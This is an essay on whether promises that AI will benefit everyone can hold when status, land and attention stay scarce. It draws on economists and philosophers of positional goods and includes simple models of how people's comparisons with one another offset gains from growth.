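# What it can mean for everyone to benefit from AI when status, land and attention stay scarce

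## Background: the promise of shared AI benefits and the idea of a positional good

AI companies and governments often promise that the benefits of artificial intelligence will reach everyone. Some things people want are hard to include in that promise. A town has only one richest household, a lake has limited shoreline, and a person has limited hours of attention to give. Economists have written about such wants since the end of the nineteenth century, often under the name of positional goods, and their work is relevant to which benefits can sensibly be promised to everyone.

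### The promises

The best-known promise to share the benefits of AI is in the charter of OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT. *OpenAI redefines its mission* (heise online, 2026) dates the charter to 2018. In it, OpenAI says its mission is to ensure that artificial general intelligence (AGI) "benefits all of humanity". It defines AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work, and promises to use any influence it gains over AGI's deployment "for the benefit of all". It also says its primary fiduciary duty, meaning its duty to act in someone else's interest, is to humanity. OpenAI makes these commitments to humanity as a whole and does not specify what any one person should expect to receive.

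On 26 April 2026, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, set out five principles for the company in *Our principles* (Altman, 2026). One is "universal prosperity", which he explains as "a future where everyone can have an excellent life". He plans to pursue it by giving everyone easy-to-use AI and a lot of computing power, and by driving down the cost of the infrastructure. He adds that governments may need to consider "new economic models". OpenAI (2026) repeated the principle in a policy agenda that June, and listed public wealth funds and "adaptive safety nets" among the ideas it wants to develop with policymakers.

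Governments have made a vaguer promise to a similar audience. At the AI Impact Summit in New Delhi on 19 February 2026, participants agreed on a declaration that AI's promise "is best realized only when its benefits are shared by humanity". The text published by India's Ministry of External Affairs (2026) lists endorsements from 90 countries, including the United States and China, as well as the European Union and a United Nations fund for agricultural development. The signatories mostly have in mind access to affordable connections and AI resources, so that every country can use AI for its own citizens. The frameworks they mention for achieving this are voluntary.

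Elon Musk, who runs Tesla and SpaceX, has been the most specific about how much people would receive. In November 2023 he told Rishi Sunak, then the British prime minister, that AI would bring a "universal high income" rather than a universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone that covers the essentials. Fortune (2023) quotes him calling this "some sort of level up, or an equalizer". On 17 April 2026 he proposed it as a policy in a post reproduced in Reason's *Elon Musk's Mistaken Call for a 'Universal High Income'* (2026). He called for cheques from the US federal government and argued that they would cause no inflation because robots and AI would produce so much. That proposal would cover Americans at most. By July he was again describing benefits for everyone. In an interview with The Economist, transcribed in *Elon Musk on AI* (2026), he predicted an age in which "anyone can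 have anything they can think of".

Most objections to Musk concern whether the abundance will arrive and who will get it. The investor Vinod Khosla replied to Musk that money might stop mattering by 2036, but "only if the politics permits this great abundance" (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Elon Musk's vision of a post-money future got mocked*). Khosla fears that a small elite could thrive while everyone else loses economic security. The magazine *Reason* doubts that AI will cause mass unemployment, and expects a generous universal income to keep people at home just when they should be finding new work.

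A user of X asked, if everybody has a billion dollars, "what determines who gets the penthouse suite?" Elon Musk answered that "everyone can have a penthouse if they want", because output will be several orders of magnitude (several factors of ten) higher than today. NDTV reports his answer in *Elon Musk Envisions A Future Where "Everyone Can Have A Penthouse"*, and Barchart dates it to 18 April 2026.

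Musk can promise everyone a penthouse's comforts, but not its position above other homes. Robots could presumably build a great many large, bright flats with terraces. But a penthouse is also the top floor, and a tower has only one. Every household could live on a top floor only if each had its own tower, and then nobody would look down on the neighbours' roofs any more.

According to Stanciuc (2026), in *“AI, or SI, pardon me” will give you better healthcare*, Musk told reporters at the White House on 29 September 2026 that everyone in the world could have better medical care than anyone present, himself included. This may prove too optimistic, but it is consistent, because the benchmark is the best care available in 2026, which stays fixed as everyone's care improves. The penthouse, by contrast, is measured by its height above the neighbours, so its benchmark moves whenever they do.

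### One lakeside house

A small example shows the difficulty. Ten households live in a town with one house on the lake. The poorest household consumes 10 units of manufactured goods a year, the next 20, and so on up to 100 for the richest. Then AI lets every household consume ten times as much. The poorest now consumes 100 units, as much as the richest did before, and the richest consumes 1,000.

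By most ordinary measures, this is an enormous gain for everybody. But there is still only one lakeside house, so nine households still live somewhere else, and every household ranks the same in wealth as it did before.

The house and the rank stay scarce for different reasons. The house is a *fixed-supply good*: nobody can increase the total, and this would be true even if the ten households never gave each other a thought. Being the richest household, by contrast, consists of nothing except the comparison. Economists call something a *positional good* when its value to the person who has it depends on how much of it others have. The largest car in town is an example. It loses something for its owner on the day a neighbour buys a larger one, although the car itself has not changed. (The lakeside house may be positional as well, if its owners enjoy it partly because nobody else has one. If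 they only want to swim, it is just scarce.)

The owners of the largest car get mostly *status* from it, which is how highly others regard them relative to other people. How much they get depends on their *reference group*, the people they compare themselves with, such as neighbours or colleagues. A family that compared itself with its grandparents would find the tenfold gain huge, while one that looked only at the other nine households would see no change in its position.

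In economics, an externality is an effect of someone's decision on people who had no part in it. The usual example is smoke from a factory. A *positional externality* is the loss that one person's gain in standing or display imposes on those who compare themselves with that person. Someone who buys a larger car than their neighbour's, for example, lowers the neighbour's standing without meaning to and without paying for it.

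A *Pareto improvement*, named after the Italian economist Vilfredo Pareto, is a change that makes at least one person better off and nobody worse off. Benefiting everyone is a slightly stricter standard, because each person has to gain. A change that leaves anyone worse off meets neither standard.

Suppose now that the gains in the town are uneven. Nine households become ten times richer, while the richest goes from 100 units to only 250. That family has two and a half times the goods it used to have, but it has dropped from first place to eighth. The change is a Pareto improvement if we measure only goods, since every household has more. If we instead measure how well off people are by their own standards, the answer depends on how much the family minds being eighth. If it minds enough, it is worse off despite having more goods, and the change is not a Pareto improvement.

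### Where the idea comes from

Accounts of positional goods usually begin with the American economist Thorstein Veblen. In *The Theory of the Leisure Class* (1899), he argued that people accumulate wealth chiefly to rank well against the people they class themselves with. He thought wealth brings honour only when others can see it, so people spend in ways that show it. He called this conspicuous consumption. One of his examples is servants in livery with spacious quarters of their own, whose comfort advertises their master's means. Lower down the social scale, he describes husbands who work as hard as they can so that their wives can display the leisure the household is supposed to enjoy.

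In Veblen's account, this race continues because people get used to each new level of wealth, which then pleases them little more than the old one did, and because they want a lead over others, which they can always wish were larger. Veblen argued that if people wanted only subsistence and comfort, industry might at some point satisfy the wants of a whole community. But because they want to excel one another, "no general increase of the community's wealth" can come close to doing so, however equally the wealth is spread. This is a problem for Musk's "equalizer". Equal incomes would close the gaps between people, which many would welcome, but would not satisfy those who want to be ahead.

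Veblen observed and mocked the society around him without measuring anything. He accepted that people also want comfort, security and power for their own sake, but argued that rivalry is their main motive. A reader can agree that this rivalry exists and still doubt that it matters most.

In *Economic Possibilities for our Grandchildren* (1930), written during the slump, John Maynard Keynes predicted that living standards in "progressive countries" would be four to eight times higher a century later. Barring major wars and a large rise in population, he thought, the struggle for subsistence would by then be over, or nearly so, and a fifteen-hour week might be enough to satisfy people's remaining urge to work. Present-day forecasts of AI abundance closely resemble this prediction, and Keynes saw the obvious objection that human needs have no limit.

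Keynes divided human needs into two kinds. People feel absolute needs whatever the situation of others, but feel relative needs only if satisfying them "lifts us above" other people. He conceded that relative needs may be insatiable, "for the higher the general level, the higher still are they". His prediction that the economic problem would be solved rests on absolute needs alone.

Keynes returns to relative needs later in the essay, as a moral question. He expected that once accumulating wealth had lost its social importance, people would regard the love of money as a slightly disgusting illness and no longer feel obliged to applaud those who had it. This may be so, but he is forecasting that people will esteem something other than money, which would not make esteem less scarce. He looked forward to honouring those who can teach others to spend the day well, but if honouring means picking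 some people out, most people will still go without it.

Fred Hirsch, a British economist, applied the problem to economic growth in *Social Limits to Growth* (1976), which gave positional goods their name. He distinguished the material economy, whose output rises with productivity, from the positional economy of goods, jobs and places that are scarce by nature or by social arrangement, or that get worse as more people use them. He compared the positional economy to a crowd of spectators, where one person who stands on tiptoe sees better, but when everyone does it, no one sees better and everyone's feet hurt. In education, a central example, employers ask for higher degrees as more people earn them, so each applicant has to study longer to reach the same job. Hirsch expected the pressure to get worse as countries became richer, because people whose material needs are met turn to competing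 for positional goods.

Hirsch's category was broad enough to include both a lakeside house and the top social position in a town. Robert Frank, an American economist, used the term more narrowly in 1985, in the book *Choosing the Right Pond* and the article *The Demand for Unobservable and Other Nonpositional Goods*. For Frank, a good is positional to the extent that people value it by how it compares with what others have. This definition let him bring the idea into the ordinary economics of consumer choice.

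The argument is roughly that neighbours can see a household's car but not its savings or insurance, and they may never learn how safe its members are at work. A household that wants to move up therefore has a reason to shift money from what is hidden to what is visible, and so does every other household. If all ten in the lakeside town give up a week's holiday to pay for a larger car, the order of the cars stays the same and every household has lost its holiday. Each household's choice is reasonable, because if it alone kept its holiday, it would slip down the order. But all ten would be better off if they agreed to buy smaller cars.

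This makes Frank's position more hopeful than Veblen's. Nobody can produce more first places, but people can waste less in competing for them, and a tax or rule that restrains everyone's display equally might leave them all better off. It also means that abundance alone does not solve the problem, because people in a richer town can compete in the same way with more expensive cars.

### The question for a promise to everyone

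Is a promise to benefit everyone still coherent if some of what people value cannot grow? A promise is coherent here if at least one possible outcome would make it true. This question is separate from whether OpenAI or the governments that met in New Delhi will keep their promises, and from Khosla's worry about politics. It would remain even if all of them acted in good faith and robots were as productive as Musk expects.

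A promise to make each household in the town richer than the other nine contradicts itself, but all ten can coherently be promised more manufactured goods than they have today, or better medical care than Musk now gets. "Benefits all of humanity" is harder to classify because it depends on what counts as a benefit. OpenAI has not specified whether the family that has two and a half times its old wealth but ranks eighth in town has benefited.

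## Which scarce goods are positional and which are only scarce

Writers often call both the lakeside house and the rank of richest household positional goods, because the term has more than one meaning. Besides the definitions of Hirsch and Frank, a third comes from Harry Brighouse and Adam Swift's *Equality, Priority, and Positional Goods* (2006), and most philosophers now follow it, according to Tyssedal's *What is a positional good?* (2025). Their main examples are education, legal representation and political influence, which people use to compete for something else.

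Drissen discusses beachfront property in *A Losing Game*. Some authors call it positional because nobody can make more of it, others because its owners value it less once their friends have some too. A second beach would ease the shortage, but it would also let more of the owners' friends buy beachfront property, so the owners would value theirs less.

### Four kinds of good and two tests

It helps to separate four kinds of scarce good: pure rank, goods that people value by comparison, fixed-supply goods that they value for themselves, and instruments of competition. Two thought experiments do most of the sorting. For the doubling test, suppose that everyone's holding of the good doubled overnight, and ask who would gain. For the hiding test, suppose that people could no longer see what anyone else had, and ask whether the good would lose value. (Employers, judges and referees can still see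 everything. Only the people who have the good or want it lose sight of one another.)

The opera singer Maria Callas demanded one dollar more than the second-highest-paid singer at any house where she performed. In 1965, the basketball player Bill Russell insisted on a contract for $100,001 because his rival Wilt Chamberlain had one for $100,000. Both examples come from *Priority and Position* (Freiman, 2014). Callas and Russell wanted the last dollar purely for rank. Doubling every singer's fee would not raise anyone's rank, and if singers could not find out one another's fees, Callas's extra dollar would be worth only what it could buy.

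Whenever one person rises in rank, someone else falls, but the winner's gain need not equal the loser's loss. A promotion might give one person 5 units of well-being and take 1 unit, or 10, from a rival. Drissen therefore objects to calling such competitions "zero-sum", which means that gains and losses cancel out, and prefers "win-lose". If people care about their ranks, a reshuffle makes someone worse off, so it is never a Pareto improvement, though it can still do more good than harm.

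A car that impresses the neighbours is a good that people value by comparison. If everyone's car became twice as good, they would all ride more comfortably, but no car would stand out more than before. If neighbours could not see each other's cars, the owner of the best one would lose the chance to impress them, and the owner of the worst might be relieved. But not all comparison is about status. Tyssedal points out that someone's headphones may sound worse to them after they try a better pair, even when they are alone.

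A quiet beach is a fixed-supply good, but if a second one appeared along the coast, everyone who likes quiet beaches could gain. Swimmers would enjoy the water just as much without knowing who else had a beach. Other people's wealth hurts them only if it drives up the price or brings a crowd. Doubling everyone's income without adding beaches would not help, because the same people would still outbid the others.

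Tyssedal thinks that economists who follow Frank have neglected one of Hirsch's main points, that people can wear themselves out competing for such goods without caring about status at all. If two households want the same stretch of shore for swimming, each has a reason to work longer hours than the other, even if neither feels any envy.

Applicants use degrees to compete for jobs. If every applicant studied for twice as long, they might all learn more, but the same people would probably get the same jobs. Freiman gives the example of a race in which some runners start ahead of others. Moving every starting gate forward by the same distance improves nobody's chances. But unlike the car, a degree works just as well when rivals can't see it, because an applicant still loses the job to a better-qualified candidate he has never heard of.

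| Kind of good | If everyone's holding doubled | If people could not see what others had |
|---|---|---|
| Pure rank (first place) | Nobody would gain | It would lose nearly all its value |
| Good valued by comparison (an impressive car) | Everyone would gain in comfort, nobody in standing | The best placed would lose, the worst placed might gain |
| Fixed-supply good valued for itself (a quiet beach) | Everyone who has some would gain, but it cannot happen | It would keep its value |
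| Instrument of competition (a degree) | Nobody would gain in the competition | It would keep its value |

A beach is not a positional good, because its value to a swimmer does not depend on how much beach other people have. First place is both positional and in fixed supply.

### Harder cases

Most real goods are mixtures, and the tests work best on one reason for wanting them at a time.

A vaccine looks positional during a shortage. People compete for it and envy those who have had it; Protasi, in *The Things We Envy*, mentions the COVID-19 vaccine as something people could envy. But if the supply doubled, more people would be safe and nobody would be less safe, and a secret vaccination protects as well as a public one. Other people's doses may even help, since there are then fewer people to catch the disease from. The shortage is also temporary. Freiman notes that at any given moment every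 good is in fixed supply, even apples, so that a rich buyer can outbid a poor one, but growers can produce more apples. Envy is therefore a poor guide to whether a good is positional. (Brighouse and Swift would add that health has a competitive side, because a healthier applicant can work longer and harder than a sick one. For most people this is a small part of why they want to be well.)

An Olympic gold medal is almost purely a mark of rank. Cass (2023), in *Positional Goods and Social Equality*, calls such goods "position-defined", because to have one is to rank above everyone else. If the organisers gave gold to every athlete who reached a set standard, there would be more medals, but a medal would no longer show that its holder was the best, which is presumably what many competitors want it to show. A runner may also want to finish within a certain time, and any number of runners can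 do that.

A city-centre flat is mostly a fixed-supply good. Its owner can walk to work whether or not anyone else knows the address. But the address may also impress people, and it may come with a place at a sought-after school, which helps a child compete with others. Faster trains could give many more people a short journey to the centre without making any more addresses exclusive.

The teaching that comes with a university place is not positional, since one student can learn physics without making another's knowledge of it worth less. But students also use the degree to compete with others, and getting in is itself a distinction. Protasi observes that people prize Ivy League degrees partly because admission is so difficult. A university that admitted everyone could not offer that distinction, though it might still teach them all well.

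Political influence is purely positional, unlike a degree, which also provides learning. Freiman points out that doubling everyone's votes would give no one more power. Influence can be shared equally, but it can't increase for everyone at once. Hiding it makes little difference, since a lobbyist can be just as effective in private, and perhaps more so.

A handmade chair is harder to classify, because it depends on why the buyer wants it. If the buyer only wants to sit comfortably, a factory-made chair may do as well. If the buyer wants to own the only one in the street, the chair is valued by comparison. But some people like a chair because a person made it, and would like it as much if nobody else saw it. The supply of handmade chairs is limited by the hours that people are willing to spend making them. Tyssedal cites the economist Roy Harrod, who in 1958 counted mansions and private parks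 among the things that only a minority could ever have, because they need so much personal service. A chair needs less labour, so everyone could own some handmade furniture, though on average no more than one person could make.

### When taking from some people helps others

Levelling down means taking something from the better off without giving it to anyone else. It usually seems pointless, and critics of equality complain that egalitarians have to see some good in it. Brighouse and Swift argue that positional goods are different, because a positional good's absolute value to the people who have it depends on "their relative standing with respect to the good in question". In their example, which Freiman quotes, preventing some people from getting doctorates doesn't improve the education of those with master's degrees, but it improves their chances in the labour market.

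Leveling down can give people who are worse off a better chance of a job and its salary, which is worth having even for someone who does not care how much other people earn. So people who want to help the worse off can have a reason to level down even if they do not value equality for its own sake. Brighouse and Swift add that this "has nothing to do with envy".

The argument works best for a lawsuit. Suppose one side has five experienced barristers and the other has one junior barrister. A rule that allowed each side only one junior barrister would improve the weaker side's chance of winning, even though its lawyer would be no better.

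Tyssedal imagines ten candidates for three attractive jobs, which go to the three with the most education. Narrowing the gaps in education without changing the candidates' order doesn't change who gets the jobs. If all ten end up with the same education, employers have to choose in some other way, and there are still only three jobs. Tyssedal concludes that levelling down does not in general help worse-placed people, and that the mere possibility of doing better under a new selection method is too slight a benefit to count.

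This seems too harsh. If employers drew lots for the good jobs, the seven who would have missed out would each have a three-in-ten chance of one instead of none, which most people would prefer. The top three would drop from certainty to the same odds. But Tyssedal is right that everything depends on what replaces the degree. If employers turned to family connections instead, the seven might be no better off.

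Freiman objects that the number of good jobs can grow. In his example, Mary, who has a master's degree, loses a research post to Donna, who has a doctorate. Donna then cures cancer and uses her new funding to hire Mary for a better job than the one she lost. Freiman admits that the story is stylised, but it shows that one person's extra education can improve another's prospects, even if the other person loses a particular job because of it. Cass concludes that education is only "position-sensitive", and adds that governments could weaken the link between degrees and jobs, for instance by making employers ignore qualifications that the work does not require.

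In *More on Positional Goods* (2004), a blog post with the abstract of an early version of his paper with Swift, Brighouse grants that an unequal distribution may leave people worse off in one respect but better off overall. Their argument therefore gives a reason to hold back people who are better placed, but the benefits of growth may outweigh it. The argument is strongest where the prize cannot grow, as in a lawsuit or an election.

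### Being listened to

An audience is scarce because listening takes time, and people are awake for only about sixteen hours a day. If everyone wanted a hundred listeners, each person could speak to theirs for less than ten minutes a day, even if people did nothing else. On average, people cannot receive more hours of human attention than they give. Two friends can easily listen to each other for an hour each, but not everyone can be famous at once.

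The total supply of human attention is fixed, but people want attention for different reasons. Someone who wants to be understood by a friend loses nothing if a stranger has a million followers. A singer who wants more followers than anyone else wants rank, and would lose interest if nobody could see the counts. A candidate in an election uses an audience to compete, and needs to reach more voters than the opponent does.

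An AI system can listen without using up anyone's waking hours, so the supply of listening can grow. That may be enough for someone who wants to think aloud or complain at three in the morning. But when a friend listens, people may value it partly because the friend chose to spend the hour on them instead of on something else. An AI that can hold any number of conversations at once gives up nothing comparable. A widower who wants to talk about his wife with people who knew her probably won't find an AI a good substitute.

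AI listeners might also give friends more time for the conversations that need a human. But people could just as well come to prefer talking to AI and listen to one another less.

### Positional goods in utopia

In *Deep Utopia* (2024), Bostrom imagines a "solved world" in which superintelligence has made human labour obsolete and human nature can be reshaped at will. The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel, in *Evolutionary Considerations Against a Plastic Utopia* (2025), reports that Bostrom makes exceptions even in this world for positional goods, such as coming first in a contest, and for control over other people. If two people both want to win the same race outright, no technology can satisfy both.

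Schwitzgebel thinks that Bostrom underplays these limits. He argues that once an advanced AI system can copy itself, its descendants may multiply until they run short of resources and have to fight other superintelligences for every inch of ground. This argument is speculative and mainly concerns fixed supply, whereas first place would be scarce even if nothing ever reproduced. The Economist's *If AI advances mean machines can do the work* treats the two limits separately. It says that land would still constrain a world of superintelligence, and that goods which boost their owners' status would probably survive too.

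The scarcity of first places has some benefit. According to *Book Review*, Scott Alexander's review of *Deep Utopia*, Bostrom suggests sports and games as a way for people to find drama and purpose when machines can do everything else. A contest that everybody won would provide little of either. Alexander doubts that sport would survive. If scientists could predict from genes and training exactly how much each person would lift, or if the richest competitor could buy the best robot body, there would be little reason to hold the competition.

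### Whether there can be more ladders

Only one household in the lakeside town can be the richest, but another may have the best singer and another the finest garden. If the ten households were ranked in ten such ways, each could be first at something. Robert Nozick made a version of this argument in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974). He thought everyone might see themselves as near the top if they could each give more weight to what they do well.

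Suppose Ann scores 9 for wealth and 3 for music, while Ben scores 3 for wealth and 9 for music. Each gives a weight of 0.8 to their own strength and 0.2 to the other's. By Ann's weights, she scores 7.8 (0.8 × 9 + 0.2 × 3) and Ben scores 4.2. Ben's weights reverse these scores, so each person ranks first by their own weights.

Freiman uses this to argue for economic growth. Wealth pays for universities, film industries and online games, and gives people the leisure to join in. A richer society therefore has more hierarchies in which people can rank well, so its poorer members can gain self-respect even if their rank in wealth stays the same. He cites evidence that people tend to value what they are good at and compare themselves mainly with those close to them. He observes that philosophers do not usually measure themselves by how much doctors publish. If he is right, material abundance from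 AI could make self-respect easier to gain, although there could still be only one richest household.

But someone has to be at the bottom of every new ladder, so adding one helps only if people can ignore the ladders on which they do badly. This is difficult because people rank the ladders too. Even the winner of the pub quiz knows that most people think more of the best surgeon in town. Nozick's weights are also each person's own, whereas status depends on what others think. Ben can decide that music matters more than money, but he can't change Ann's weights, and she still gives him 4.2.

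Cass makes a similar point about athletes in the Paralympics. Winning an event may do a great deal for the self-respect of someone with a disability, but a winner who still faces stigma everywhere else lacks the standing of an equal citizen, which Cass considers the more important kind of status. This standing is also relative, since it means ranking below nobody, but everyone can hold it at once, which is not true of first place. Cass argues that people who had equal rights without knowing it would not yet have the status of equals, so this standing would lose its value under the hiding test.

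## Whether everyone can gain when some goods cannot grow

A promise that AI will benefit everyone could mean at least five things:

- Each person consumes more.
- Each person reaches a decent minimum.
- Each person is better off, all things considered, than they would have been without AI.
- Nobody falls behind relative to others.
- Each person gets an equal share of the gains.

Some of these conflict, as the example of the lakeside town shows. Its ten households each consume between 10 and 100 units a year, and AI is about to make the town ten times richer.

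### What each reading asks for

The easiest way to picture everyone benefiting is that everyone consumes more. *AI and the Human Condition*, an essay in the technology business newsletter Stratechery, argues that if AI can do everything, everyone can have everything. Its author wonders whether it would then matter who owns the robots "if every material desire is already met", though he finds such a world implausible.

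If a decent minimum is fixed at 50 units, four households fall short today and none would after tenfold growth. But people's idea of what is decent tends to change with what others have. Frank (2004), in *Does Rising Inequality Harm the Middle Class*, recalls Adam Smith's remark that a day labourer of his time would be ashamed to appear in public without a linen shirt, although the Greeks and Romans had lived comfortably without linen. Frank adds that crooked teeth did not mark anyone as poor in Smith's day, because even rich families could not straighten them.

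Suppose a decent life in the town requires half of what a typical household consumes. The two poorest households fall short today, and they would still fall short if everyone's consumption grew tenfold. Everyone can reach a relative minimum at once, but this requires narrower gaps between households as well as more goods.

It is strange to promise that nobody will fall behind. If the promise refers to rank, the households must stay in the same order, because one can only climb by passing another. If it refers to proportions, what each household has must grow by the same factor, so the poorest can never catch up. The town would also keep this promise if every household lost half of what it had.

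If the town instead shared the gains equally, each household would get 495 of the 4,950 units that tenfold growth adds to the original total of 550. The poorest would go from 10 units to 505 and the richest from 100 to 595. The richest household would then consume less than a fifth more than the poorest, rather than ten times as much. So a town that starts out unequal cannot share the gains equally without some households' consumption falling relative to that of others.

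Most people probably understand a benefit as being better off, all things considered, which is the hardest meaning to check. It includes health, free time and status as well as goods, to the extent that a person cares about them. It also compares life with AI to life without it, not to the past. If a household's consumption doubles but would have doubled without AI, the increase is not a benefit of AI.

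### The sceptic's argument

Someone who doubts that everyone can benefit might argue as follows:

1. To benefit people is to give them more of what they value.
2. People value rank.
3. The total amount of rank is fixed, so nobody can rise unless somebody else falls.
4. Therefore AI cannot benefit everyone.

The Cato Institute (2026), a libertarian think tank in Washington, uses the premise about fixed rank in an August commentary on inequality, saying that people can create wealth but "status is zero-sum". It adds that when one person moves up, everyone below moves down. Only the people overtaken move down. If the fifth-richest household becomes the third-richest, the five poorest households keep their rank.

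If people value rank and its total is fixed, they cannot all gain more of it. But a person can lose one thing they value and still be better off overall. Someone who takes a better-paid job with a longer commute loses free time, which they value, and may still be glad of the move. The sceptic's argument refutes a promise that everyone will rise in rank, which few people have made, but it does not rule out everyone being better off overall.

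Tenfold growth for every household in the town leaves their ranking unchanged. The sceptic who concludes that somebody is no better off must also assume that comparison with others matters so much to at least one person that the extra goods do not make up for what others have gained.

*Abundance Is an Expenditure Condition* (2026) models people who get well-being from a good that AI makes ever more cheaply, from a fixed asset such as lakeside land, and from everything else. They don't compare themselves with one another. If they all kept the land they had and got more of the AI-made good, they would all be better off. But the market might not produce that outcome. People who need less money for the cheap good can bid more for land, and a tenant who never wanted much of the cheap good would then pay a higher rent and get little in return.

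### How heavily comparison has to weigh

A formula makes the missing premise exact. Let a person's well-being, u, be

u = ln c − θ ln c̄

where c is the person's own consumption and c̄ is the typical consumption of their reference group. The comparison weight θ (theta) is the strength with which others' consumption lowers the person's well-being, from 0 (not at all) to 1 (only relative consumption matters). The natural logarithm, ln, makes equal proportional gains count equally, so that going from 10 units to 20 is worth as much as going from 100 to 200. "Typical" means the geometric mean: multiply the consumption of all ten households together and take the tenth root, which gives about 45 units.

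The formula is equivalent to u = (1 − θ) ln c + θ ln (c/c̄). Well-being is then a weighted average of how much people have and how much they have relative to others, where θ is the weight on the relative part.

If everyone's consumption grows by the same factor, g, a person's own growth adds ln g to their well-being and the group's growth subtracts θ ln g, so each person gains (1 − θ) ln g. This gain is positive whenever g is above 1, unless θ is exactly 1.

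The average of ln c over all ten households equals ln c̄, so their average well-being is (1 − θ) ln c̄. If θ = 1, this is zero however rich the town becomes, and the sceptic is right that a household can gain only what others lose. At any lower θ, average well-being rises with typical consumption.

For a tenfold rise in typical consumption, the numbers are as follows.

| Comparison weight (θ) | Shared tenfold growth is worth as much as private growth by a factor of | To gain at all, a person's own consumption must grow by a factor of more than |
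|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 1 |
| 0.2 | 6.3 | 1.6 |
| 0.5 | 3.2 | 3.2 |
| 0.8 | 1.6 | 6.3 |
| 1 | 1 (no gain) | 10 |

At θ = 0.5, a person would be just as pleased if their own consumption grew 3.2-fold and nobody else's grew. Comparing themselves with others removes a large part of people's gain, but most would be delighted with what remains.

The result does not depend on logarithms. In *Conspicuous Consumption, Inconspicuous Leisure*, Arrow and Dasgupta (2009) study identical households and assume that the harm from a small rise in average consumption is a constant fraction, θ, of the benefit from a small rise in one's own. If θ is below 1, every household gains when all consume more. Arrow and Dasgupta quote an estimate from American surveys that would put θ at about a third.

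Frank asks whether you would rather earn $110,000 where others earn $200,000, or $100,000 where others earn $85,000, and reports that a substantial share of people choose the lower salary. By the formula, anyone with a θ above about 0.11 would do so, because it costs them less than a tenth of their income and puts them ahead of people who would otherwise earn nearly twice as much as they do. Someone with a θ of 0.12 would still keep 88 per cent of the benefit of shared growth. People can therefore make such choices without caring more about rank than wealth, although those who think rank matters more often point to them, and the Cato Institute takes them as evidence for that view.

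### When some gain more than others

AI is unlikely to raise everyone's consumption by the same factor. A person gains if their own consumption grows by a factor greater than the typical person's growth factor raised to the power θ, the rule used to calculate the last column of the table. Anyone whose consumption does not grow is worse off at any θ above zero, even though nobody has taken anything from them. If θ is 0.2 and typical consumption grows tenfold, a person whose consumption stays the same is as badly off as if they had lost 37 per cent of it while everyone else's stayed the same.

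In the uneven case, nine households consume ten times as much as before, while the richest goes from 100 units to only 250 and drops to eighth place. Typical consumption grows by a factor of 8.7, so the household that used to be richest gains only if its θ is below about 0.42.

Equal shares cause a milder version of the same problem. If every household gets 495 more units, the richest household's consumption grows about sixfold, but typical consumption grows twelvefold because the poorer households start with so little. The richest household remains the richest but ends up worse off if its θ is above about 0.71.

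| | Every household grows tenfold | Every household gets 495 more units | Nine grow tenfold, the richest 2.5-fold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each consumes more | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Each reaches 50 units | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Each reaches half of typical consumption | No | Yes | No |
| Nobody falls behind in proportion | Yes | No | No |
| Each gets an equal share of the gain | No | Yes | No |
| Each is better off, all things considered | If θ is below 1 | If θ is below 0.71 | If θ is below 0.42 |

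### How competition can use up part of the gain

So far the households have not reacted to one another. But people who care how they compare with others will spend money and time to improve their standing, which can waste some of the gain.

Frank (2005), in *Positional Externalities Cause Large and Preventable Welfare Losses*, likens this to an arms race. Two rival countries divide their resources between weapons and domestic consumption. Falling behind the rival in weapons is more dangerous than falling behind in living standards, so each country arms to match the other, and both end up poorer and no safer. If falling behind in living standards were just as bad, there would be no race, because a country would lose as much from lower relative consumption as it gained from having more weapons.

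Frank thinks houses are like the weapons and holidays are like domestic consumption. He reports that most people would rather have a 3,000-square-foot house where others have 2,000 square feet than a 4,000-square-foot house where others have 6,000. But they would rather have four weeks of holiday where others have six than two weeks where others have one. These answers do not prove his view, though he may well be right about houses. By the formula, the first answer requires a θ for houses above 0.26 and the second a θ for holidays below 0.39, so someone with a θ of 0.3 for both would give both answers.

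A numerical example shows how large the waste might be. Suppose houses account for half of each household's well-being, with a θ of 0.5, and things the neighbours cannot see, such as savings, account for the other half, with no comparison. A household with 100 units cannot control what its neighbours build, so it does best to spend 50 on its house and 50 on the rest. If all the households could agree to limit spending on houses, they would spend 33 on houses and 67 on the rest, and each would gain as much as from a 6 per cent rise in everyone's consumption. If θ were also 0.5 for the unseen things, an even split would be best for everyone, with no waste. Growth does not make the waste worse in this example. With 1,000 units each, the households again split their spending evenly, and a limit is again worth 6 per cent.

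As with degrees, people can get drawn into such a race without feeling envy. In his 2004 lecture, Frank says that American schools tend to be better where houses cost more, so a family has to keep up with what others spend on housing or send its children to a below-average school. By his figures, the median new house in the United States grew from 1,500 square feet in 1970 to more than 2,300 in 2000, while the median family's real income hardly changed. He argues that when the richest build bigger houses, they change what people just below them consider acceptable, and so on down the income scale. If he is right, AI wealth that goes mainly to the top could make life more expensive for people in the middle.

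Hopkins and Kornienko (2004), in *Running to Keep in the Same Place*, model display as a game in which people care how their consumption of one visible good ranks against others'. In their model, everyone spends more on that good than is efficient. In a richer society, almost everyone spends even more on it, and people at each level of income are worse off. Their 2002 working paper with the same title found that display also takes a larger share of income in a richer society.

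This compares people with the same income in two different societies, so it does not show that growth does harm. A household with 50 units is fifth from the bottom in the town today and would be last in a town ten times as rich. But if every income in the town grows tenfold, that household has 500 units and is still fifth from the bottom.

Hopkins and Kornienko (2009), in *Status, Affluence, and Inequality*, compare people at the same rank before and after incomes change. They find that everyone gains if all incomes rise and the gaps between them do not narrow. People spend on display to stay ahead of those just below them, and they have to spend more when those people are close behind. Extra income for the poorest makes them better off, but it can leave people in the middle worse off even if their own incomes have risen too.

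Tenfold growth for every household meets the condition, and so do equal shares, which leave the gaps at 10 units. In this model, the richest household gains from equal shares because it keeps first place and has more to spend. Under the formula with θ, it may lose because its lead has shrunk. Whether it gains can therefore depend on whether people care about their rank or their distance from others.

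Hopkins (2021), in *Cardinal Sins?*, models people who care about how far they are above or below others. If they dislike being below others and enjoy being above them, the best possible restraint on display makes everyone better off. If they dislike being below others but are also uncomfortable being above them, the best possible restraint makes the rich worse off. Hopkins compares the rich in that case to a factory that pollutes a river without being harmed itself, so making it pay helps the people downstream at its expense. He also finds that when people are rivals over this distance, higher incomes for the rich can lower the well-being of the middle classes even if middle-class incomes stay the same, which cannot happen in the models based on rank.

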